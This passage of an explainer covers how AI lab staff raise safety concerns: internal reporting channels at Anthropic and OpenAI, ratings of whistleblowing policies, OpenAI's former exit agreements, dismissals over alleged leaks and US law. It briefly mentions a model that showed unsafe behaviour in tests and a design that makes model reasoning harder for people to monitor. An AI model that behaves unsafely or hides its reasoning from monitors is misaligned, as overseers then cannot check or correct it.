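Any pattern is tentative, because there is only one clear success and a few partial ones. The staff who prevailed had mostly made a specific claim about a particular product that someone could check quickly. Anthropic's safety team said that one model might help make one kind of weapon, and a week of tests was enough to find out. The Superalignment team asked for a large share of a scarce resource to prevent a danger years away, and no test could have shown whether the team was right. The employees who complained about GPT-4o thought the model would probably pass.

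An employee's objection is stronger when a written rule supports it. Anthropic's policy specified what Amodei should do if the warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved correct. In the Tumbler Ridge debate, the employees also had a specific concern, and calling the police would have been little burden for OpenAI, but the company's threshold for contacting the police gave its leaders a reason to refuse. Anthropic has since loosened the rule that helped its staff, so the same warning about biological weapons would carry less force today.

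The concessions have also been small compared with what the most worried employees want. Staff have helped to obtain a week's delay and the end of one product feature, and they may have contributed to the longer pauses of 2026. They are not known to have persuaded a lab to abandon training a frontier model.

| Dispute | What staff did | What the company did | Did staff make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
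| Superalignment compute, 2023–24 | Asked repeatedly for more | Refused, then disbanded the team | No |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Complained about the one-week schedule | Kept the launch date and promised more time in future | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Warned Amodei about biological weapons | Ran more tests and released it slightly late | Probably |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, April 2025 | Criticised them anonymously in the press | Pointed to its updated framework | No known effect |
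| Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | Urged leaders to alert the police | Banned the account without alerting the police | No |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, March 2026 | Objected, as did advisers and investors | Shelved it | Partly, at most |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Urged a pause in development | Paused some training after each incident | Unclear; the incidents explain more |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Found unsafe behaviour in tests | Shelved the October release | Yes, through test results; no known dispute |
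| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Debated whether to train new models | Postponed it by at least six weeks | Unknown |

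## How can an employee raise a concern inside the company?

The Anthropic team that warned about Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its concern to the chief executive, and the OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring emailed executives. As far as anyone has reported, neither group used a formal whistleblowing channel. Such channels are mostly for people who have raised a concern directly without result, or who are afraid to raise it that way.

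### From a conversation to the board

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* draws on its writer's experience as a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers. They usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and then try an official channel before they approach the press. A reporter mostly meets people for whom those steps failed, so this experience doesn't show how often the steps work. US securities cases suggest the same order. AIWI's *AI Companies* notes that three-quarters of the people who had received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to fix the problem internally, according to the programme's 2021 report.

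A manager or colleague can often resolve a concern at once, for instance by explaining that another team ran a test that seemed to be missing. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should usually discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and product launches, because judging them requires a lot of context. Managers must promptly pass on the concerns they hear. But the manager may be the person who skipped the test, and a conversation leaves no record.

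An employee can post a concern in an internal discussion channel, which leaves a written record. One Anthropic employee has written that they would use Slack, the workplace chat service, to raise a suspected breach of the company's safety policy. Colleagues can then correct a misunderstanding within minutes. However, the accusation has the employee's name on it, and in a compartmentalised company the people who could confirm it may not be in the channel.

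An employee can next go to a person or team whose job includes receiving complaints. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least for breaches of the safety framework. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed staff to their manager, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous line. AIWI objected that company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. Since January 2026 OpenAI's Compliance team has overseen the process, though staff may still go to Legal about misconduct.

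Both companies also have an anonymous line, which California law requires large developers to offer some of their staff. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024 and promises that the company cannot trace a report through the line's metadata (OpenAI, 2026). Investigators can send questions through the line without learning who is answering. The line offers little protection if only four people knew about the skipped test, because the report's content would narrow the suspects to those four.

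An employee at OpenAI normally reaches the board through someone else. Compliance can take a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the published policy doesn't give the employee a way to require this.

### A skipped test at Anthropic

Suppose an evaluator believes that the company released a model without running the test for biological-weapons knowledge that its safety framework required. Somebody may have forgotten the test, run out of time or decided it was pointless.

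At Anthropic, the relevant document is the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). Anthropic published it in December 2025 and gave staff an updated version in February 2026. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that the update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The institute dates the version it rated to 24 March.

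The informal inquiry is useful because the current RSP relies less on fixed thresholds than the old one did. The evaluator must first find a commitment that covers the test. If Anthropic described the test in a Risk Report as part of its safeguards, dropping it without disclosing the change might be a breach. If running the test was only a staff custom, dropping it probably wouldn't be. The evaluator should also check the latest wording, because Anthropic wrote the updated reporting policy to match version 3.0 of the RSP and has been on version 3.4 since July.

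Under the December version, staff sent reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and could do so anonymously through a tool called NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That is awkward in this example because Kaplan may have approved the release the evaluator is complaining about.

A report about the officer's own behaviour went instead to Anthropic's president, who at the time was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. AIWI's summary lists no other route for a report about the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute gave the March version no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

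The institute gave Anthropic ten out of ten for having investigators with the right expertise and enough independence from the departments involved, but only five for the independence of whoever receives the report. The evaluator can expect someone competent to read the complaint, but that person may have a stake in the outcome.

The institute gave Anthropic zeros on acknowledging a report within seven days, reporting back within three months and allowing an appeal. It gives a zero when it finds no information, so these scores mean it found no promise to do these things. Anthropic may well reply quickly in practice, and California law requires monthly updates on some anonymous reports.

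Fraud, harassment and other misconduct unrelated to the RSP fall under a separate internal policy that Anthropic hasn't published. A more serious gap is in how employees can raise concerns about decisions that follow the RSP but still seem dangerous. The unpublished policy covers violations of the company's "standards", which might be broad enough to include such concerns, but outsiders can't check.

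### The same test at OpenAI

OpenAI has two procedures, and the evaluator's report could fall under either. The company lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an "AI Safety Concern". It also lists intentional violations of its policies on safe testing as "Misconduct". The right procedure therefore depends largely on why somebody skipped the test, which the evaluator may not know.

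If OpenAI treats the report as an allegation of misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to investigators, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. They gather documents, interview the people involved and decide whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The evaluator hears back within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

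A safety concern gets a much lighter review. Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can conclude that they did, or take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance promises to tell someone who reported anonymously when the review is over, but sets no deadline for finishing it.

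Whether OpenAI handles a report under its safety procedure or as misconduct could decide the outcome. Suppose a team leader skipped the test because the Safety Advisory Group agreed that it was unnecessary. Reviewers following the safety procedure could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and close the matter, even though the framework required the test. Misconduct investigators would have to determine whether those people had knowingly broken company policy. But OpenAI investigates formally only if it treats the report as misconduct, and showing that the breach was intentional may require an investigation.

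The evaluator has one good argument for the stricter procedure. OpenAI counts even an unintentional violation of AI safety law as misconduct, and California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This argument works only if OpenAI also promised the test in the framework it uses to comply with California law. An evaluator who isn't sure can report the facts and ask Compliance to consider both procedures.

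OpenAI's policy has no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no appeals process, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The conflict-of-interest check should keep executives from investigating their own cases. But after a misconduct investigation, the investigators report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any punishment, and OpenAI doesn't specify who that manager is if the chief executive is the person under investigation.

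OpenAI's policy covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so an employee can object to a reckless decision even if it broke no rule. However, such an objection gets only the light review, and OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The policy excludes purely personal disputes and doesn't protect reports that the employee knows to be false. Anthropic's published channel covers a narrower range of concerns.

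Confidentiality and the reporting route also depend on an employee's location and contract. In EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 staff, it promises to share the identity of a person who reports a concern only with authorised personnel, unless that person consents or the law requires disclosure. Elsewhere, it promises only to limit the information to people who need it. Contractors must first go to their own employer unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. If a contracting firm's staff had skipped the test without OpenAI employees being involved, a colleague who noticed would first have to report it to that firm.

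### How the labs' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as anonymous reporting and protection against retaliation. It groups the items into five categories and averages the results.

| Lab | Full policy public? | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Main evidence for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for RSP breaches only | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy, March 2026 |
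| Google | No | 4.9 | 5.6 | The company's survey answers from 2025 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy, January 2026 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and new survey answers |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | The company's survey answers from 2025 |

The 2026 scores use the latest policies Anthropic and OpenAI had published when the institute collected its evidence, but the differences between the top three are too small to mean much. Google's score rose by 0.7 even though the company said in 2026 that its policy had not changed since its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Its mark for confidentiality went from two to eight, and its mark for an appeal process went from zero to five. The most likely explanation is that the graders read the same evidence differently the second time.

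At least one of OpenAI's marks also looks wrong. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it and Future of Life Institute graders gave OpenAI ten for it in the previous edition. Restoring the ten would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6, level with Google and almost level with Anthropic.

Two of OpenAI's other marks seem generous. The company got full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, but it promises these only for reports of misconduct, not for safety concerns, the index's main focus. It also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI couldn't find one in the policy. The institute may have based that mark on OpenAI's survey answers.

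Meta's improvement is hard to interpret because the company hadn't answered the 2025 survey. Once it answered, its scores on three of the four items specific to AI safety rose from zero to ten. Some of the protections may have existed all along. Others may not be ready, since Meta told the institute it was still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Those reports would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, so an evaluator with a complaint about either executive would want to know who else reads the reports.

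xAI's score is low partly because so little is known about its policy. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the policy was private because it "Only applies to xAI employees". That is true of most internal policies and doesn't explain why outsiders shouldn't read it.

AIWI's transparency ratings measure how much a company discloses about its system for raising concerns. A company reaches Level 0 if it discloses that a policy exists, Level 1 if it publishes the policy, and Level 2 if it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. No frontier lab has reached Level 2. AIWI's main comparison table lists only OpenAI at Level 1, but the table is out of date, because AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic had published a policy.

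AIWI acknowledges that a company could reach Level 1 with a terrible policy. The Future of Life Institute's scores are meant to measure quality. Publication counts directly for only one of the 29 items, worth at most a quarter of a point overall, so Google can come second without publishing its policy. But a score based on a company's own answers is weaker evidence than one based on a document anyone can read. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

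Publication also lets critics find faults that the company can fix. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. It judged that the 13-page replacement at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision before receiving the advice, so some of these changes may not have resulted from it. But AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign for publication.

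Almost nothing is known about how well the channels work. The institute gave all five labs zero for measuring how effective their systems are. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and to have internal and external reviews, and AIWI says Anthropic once informally shared some information on how staff used the system. Regular figures on the number of reports would be welcome, though a low number could mean either that little goes wrong or that people are afraid to report it.

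### Do staff know about these channels and trust them?

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent wrote that they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected an official report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

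At least one former insider also told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone had taken the company's training on whistleblowing. A company might do this for all its training courses without bad intentions, but a worried employee might still avoid the course and never learn how the anonymous line works.

AIWI presents these findings without saying how many people it interviewed or surveyed, so "a large share" could mean only a few people. Even a unanimous answer from a small group would prove little.

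Employees who distrust their employer have more reason to answer a survey from a group that supports whistleblowers. Suppose ten employees answered and all ten distrusted their company's channel. If only a quarter of staff distrusted the channel, but they were 20 times as likely to respond as everyone else, this result would still occur about a quarter of the time. The survey could also understate distrust, since the most frightened employees may not risk answering. The quotations do show that some insiders are uninformed or afraid. That is a problem even if they are few, because one of them could be the only person who knows about a skipped test.

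AIWI has since designed a new survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover their awareness of concerns, the barriers to speaking up and the channels available. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through verified entry points and asks about trivial details that only insiders should know. It plans to publish a report.

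A careful reader of the invitation might still hesitate, because AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how respondents complete the survey. It probably means that it doesn't collect anything that identifies a person, and it should say that instead. Evaluators also won't be able to use the results to find out which company's channel is safest, because AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies.

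A lab could get better evidence by surveying its own staff. The Future of Life Institute's notes on good practice suggest an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That would still leave up to 30% who might keep quiet about a skipped test, so the company would also want to know whether its evaluators were among them.

### Outsiders who might hear staff in confidence

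An employee who doesn't trust the internal channels could first ask someone outside the company for advice. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts technical questions without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could ask these experts whether leaving out a certain kind of test is dangerous. An expert who doesn't know the model or the company can give only a general answer, and can't make the company run the test.

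The evaluator could quietly tell a compliance reviewer about the missing test. This could be the kind of reviewer Homewood and colleagues propose, or the outsider who checks Anthropic's procedures roughly once a year. The reviewer could then ask for the records of every required test and find the gap during a routine check, so managers would have no reason to suspect that anyone had complained. This protects a source better than a hotline does, especially on a small team, but it works only if reviewers may speak to staff privately and are thorough enough that asking for all the records seems normal.

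Embedded evaluators would be easier to reach because they would work inside the company for longer. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. OpenAI was running a pilot with METR before these promises. It told the Future of Life Institute that METR was regularly assessing the risks of automated AI research and of losing control of AI.

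METR's work at OpenAI concerned the models and their behaviour. As described, neither the pilot nor METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave staff a confidential way to report their managers. OpenAI also had the right to redact METR's report on the attack, which shows that an outside evaluator may have little freedom to use what they learn. An embedded outsider could help the evaluator with the skipped test only if they were allowed to meet employees alone, keep their names from the company and take a serious complaint to the board.

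Staff would also need to know that they were allowed to talk to embedded evaluators. The versions of the two companies' reporting policies discussed here predate the September promises, so neither covers these conversations. OpenAI's January 2026 policy lists the unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Unless OpenAI has since told its staff in writing that embedded evaluators are an exception, an employee who confides in one could be violating that policy, even though it is meant to protect people who speak up.

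## What does it cost to speak up?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says all three had mishandled sensitive information.

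A dismissed employee loses a salary and any shares that haven't vested. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, wrote that it forbade them from criticising the company for life and that even admitting the agreement existed was a violation. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

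Because of the secrecy, those who had signed couldn't warn colleagues what awaited them. Outsiders who heard little criticism from former employees also couldn't know that many had promised to keep quiet.

In two cases Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Most people gave in. After one former employee refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the share sales the company arranges. He would have kept his shares but might have been unable to sell them for years.

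The agreements became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, wrote about his decision on the forum LessWrong. Vox published its first article about them on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

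Former employees then gave Vox the documents. Altman had signed the papers of the holding company that managed employees' equity, and those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel vested shares and decide who could sell. Executives sign many long documents, so his signature doesn't prove he had read those clauses. Kwon's position was more awkward because he had signed a separation letter that stated the threat in one plain sentence.

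On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reports that the company also said it wouldn't enforce the promises not to criticise it or recruit its staff. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, but made an exception for existing agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let critics take part in share sales.

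According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have released more, since few people would announce it.

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. It also reports that a letter dated 1 July 2024 asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm KKC, called the contracts illegal.

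This accusation was more serious than the one about public criticism. According to Transformer, the agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising a concern with a regulator. OpenAI said its policy had never barred such reports. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

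### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. According to AIWI, the vested equity he was risking was worth about $2 million and made up 85% of his family's net worth. If that net worth included the equity, the family would have had about $350,000 left without it.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity, because OpenAI's memo of 23 May also covered people who had refused to sign. At first this was unclear, and Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentioned a former employee who believed their equity was gone, without establishing whether the new policy would restore it. When Kokotajlo made his decision, he had to assume he would lose the money. If OpenAI is right that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, the threat kept people quiet for years even though the company never carried it out.

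Kokotajlo had risked $2 million for the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still prevented him from publishing confidential evidence to support his criticism. In June 2024 his only specific public complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that such agreements might explain why the accusations seemed to lack substance.

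### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Five still worked at a lab. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

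**No agreements against criticism.** Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested shares. The labs have adopted this principle more than the letter's other principles. OpenAI had largely adopted it twelve days before the letter appeared. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Much less is known about the exit terms at Google DeepMind and xAI.

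Current and former employees should be able to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, with anonymity they can verify. OpenAI and Anthropic partly meet this standard with their anonymous lines, but the reports go to company staff, who decide what to pass on. No lab is known to offer one channel that reaches all three.

Employees should be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. The labs sometimes allow this. In March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, its research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was "worth it", and that he was proud to work where people could speak their minds. *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026) reported that Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety there, asked for independent lawyers to examine the new contract language.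 Seven months later, Wang was one of the three researchers OpenAI fired. There is no evidence that her posts about the Pentagon were the reason, but colleagues who remember them may wonder whether they were.

The letter's signatories said companies should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. No lab is known to have adopted this principle, and OpenAI's current policy lists unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. Labs have an understandable objection that the letter doesn't settle who decides whether a process has failed. If the employee decides, anyone who loses an argument could claim the right to publish.

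Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", which does not commit the company to any of the letter's four principles.

### Dismissals over alleged leaks

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman five months earlier.

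Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said he had also sent board members a memo about OpenAI's weak security, and that the company told him it was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

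Both sides agree that he shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have fired a less troublesome employee for the same thing. To judge either question, anyone outside OpenAI would need to see the document and know how the company had treated other staff who shared similar ones.

The dismissals of October 2026 raise much the same problem. In September The Information had published an article about the design of Astra, which reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected that Korbak, Wang and their colleague Mikita Balesni had passed details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with this person on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later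 OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three deny that they were the source of the article. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who support whistleblowers, adds that she reported the mistake within minutes.

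OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. The company has published no evidence for these claims, and the three say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because a careful researcher worried about hackers would use them as well as someone leaking secrets.

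The lack of detail may frighten other employees more than a clear accusation would. If OpenAI had said that someone sent an outsider a diagram of a model, other employees would know not to do that. Without such detail, a cautious employee may avoid outside researchers altogether. The three wrote in their letter that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", Engadget reports. Wang later said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An unnamed OpenAI research leader replied to the letter in an internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

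Anthropic has been clearer about what its employees can share. In October 2026 it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic researcher can check those categories before talking to METR.

### Leak tracing and the case for secrecy

In February 2026, news reports described a tool that OpenAI's security team had built to trace leaks. According to AIWI's summary, it was a special version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. When the team gave it a news article containing leaked information, it searched for the places where that information appeared and for the employees who had access to them.

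A few details can be enough to narrow the search for a leaker. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and an article contains three secrets, each known to 10% of them. If access to one secret had nothing to do with access to the others, only about five people would know all three. The real number would be larger, because people on the same project know the same things. Access also doesn't prove that someone leaked, so the search could direct suspicion at an innocent person. An anonymous source can reduce the risk by giving a reporter fewer details, although this makes the story harder to confirm.

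OpenAI has good reasons to look for leaks. Police recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, Free Press Journal reports. A rival that learns how a model works can save months of research, and may be less careful. The Right to Warn letter accepts that companies may protect trade secrets. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, discussing the October dismissals, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three.

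Secrecy is hardest to justify when the secret is a safety problem. The three researchers say they had objected inside OpenAI to new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand. Such a design is commercially valuable, so OpenAI has a reason to hide it. But people who study how to monitor AI need to know about it, and a general description might be enough.

### Costs that don't appear on a payslip

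A lab can punish a critic without firing them. A manager can leave someone off the next important project, and if the company restricts information by project, that person soon knows less and has less to contribute. Such retaliation is hard to prove because managers often move people between projects. Critics may also find it harder to publish. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

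Foreign employees who lose their jobs for speaking up may also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Employees may consider this risk even if no manager mentions it.

Speaking up can also strain friendships, because colleagues are often friends and may hear only the company's version. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. OpenAI has also said publicly that the three mishandled sensitive information. That could make it harder for them to find another job in the field, since only a few companies train frontier models and all of them have secrets to protect.

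The damage to a career varies widely. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund. Nanda still works at Google DeepMind more than two years after signing the Right to Warn letter under his own name. Of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection, three founded organisations and one still works for the company they complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

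Whistleblowers may also lose influence. An employee who leaves can no longer check the next model's test results or argue with the person who approves them. Someone who stays after a public complaint may find that executives stop asking for their opinion. The loss isn't always permanent. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI and later joined its board.

### Unvested shares and selling after a listing

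For many employees, the largest financial cost is losing unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before his shares had vested. The company doesn't need a special clause to take them away.

Even vested shares are of little immediate use if the holder can't sell them. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months there. He has about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his wealth, which he can't sell until the company goes public and the lock-up ends. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*. Ho still said publicly that the leading labs were overvalued, although he would lose money if investors agreed with him.

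A hypothetical employee has $1 million in vested shares and $3 million that will vest evenly over three years. She thinks she has a 30% chance of being dismissed if she criticises the company in public. The table multiplies that chance by the value she would lose. It ignores tax and counts shares she can't sell as worthless, which exaggerates the loss in the first row.

| Hypothetical situation | Value she could lose | Average loss at a 30% risk |
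|---|---|---|
| The company is private and would bar her from selling her vested shares | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| The company is listed and she has sold her vested shares | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| She has sold her vested shares, then the share price doubles | $6 million | $1.8 million |

A listing therefore makes her vested shares safe once she can sell them, and $1 million in the bank would help her through a period without work. But if the share price rises, she has more to lose by speaking than before the listing.

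Vesting also gives her a reason to wait. If she has already decided to resign, staying another three months earns her $250,000 in newly vested shares. Each quarter, she can tell herself that she will speak up after the next vesting date, while the problem she wants to report gets worse.

After a listing, her warning could also cost her colleagues money. If it made the share price fall by 10%, a colleague with $4 million in shares would lose $400,000 on paper. Everyone in the office could see the fall on the day she spoke, which they couldn't have done before the listing, and some would blame her.

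### Terms still in use in late 2026

Confidentiality agreements are still standard, and OpenAI did not change its own when it withdrew its ban on criticism. Its mutual non-disparagement agreements from before May 2024 also remained in force, and it never ruled out negotiating new ones with individual employees.

It is less clear whether OpenAI can still decide who may sell shares. The company replaced its profit-sharing units with ordinary equity when it restructured in October 2025 and has granted restricted stock units since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). The new terms for selling shares don't seem to be public. At Anthropic, most existing shareholders still have to wait for the lock-up to end, whether or not they have criticized the company.

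Meta used a different kind of clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting a critical book about the company that she published in 2025. Her contract required her to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Transformer reports that the restrictions were still in force late that year. At a public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever Facebook came up and left her fellow speaker to answer. She hadn't worked on frontier models, but an AI researcher at Meta with a similar clause could face the same treatment.

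Google DeepMind and xAI have disclosed too little for outsiders to know whether they use comparable terms. A researcher with a job offer from either company could ask to see its standard exit agreement before accepting, when they have no shares to lose by rejecting its terms.

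## Whom may an employee tell under the law?

American and European laws protect some reports even when the employee has signed a confidentiality agreement, but the protection depends on who makes the report, who receives it, and whether it concerns illegal conduct or a danger that breaks no law.

Much of what could be dangerous in AI development is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that, with a little manipulation, provides extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway, a tester who warns the government may not be reporting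 a violation, and California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of violations.

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but none for AI labs. State courts sometimes stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clear public policy, but even lawyers often can't predict when they will.

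Trade secret law is another obstacle, because test results and training methods can be trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The immunity applies only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

This is a general description of the laws, not legal advice, and a detail of an employee's contract can change whom they may legally tell. Many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations, according to Kodama and Chen.

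### Reporting a catastrophic risk in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

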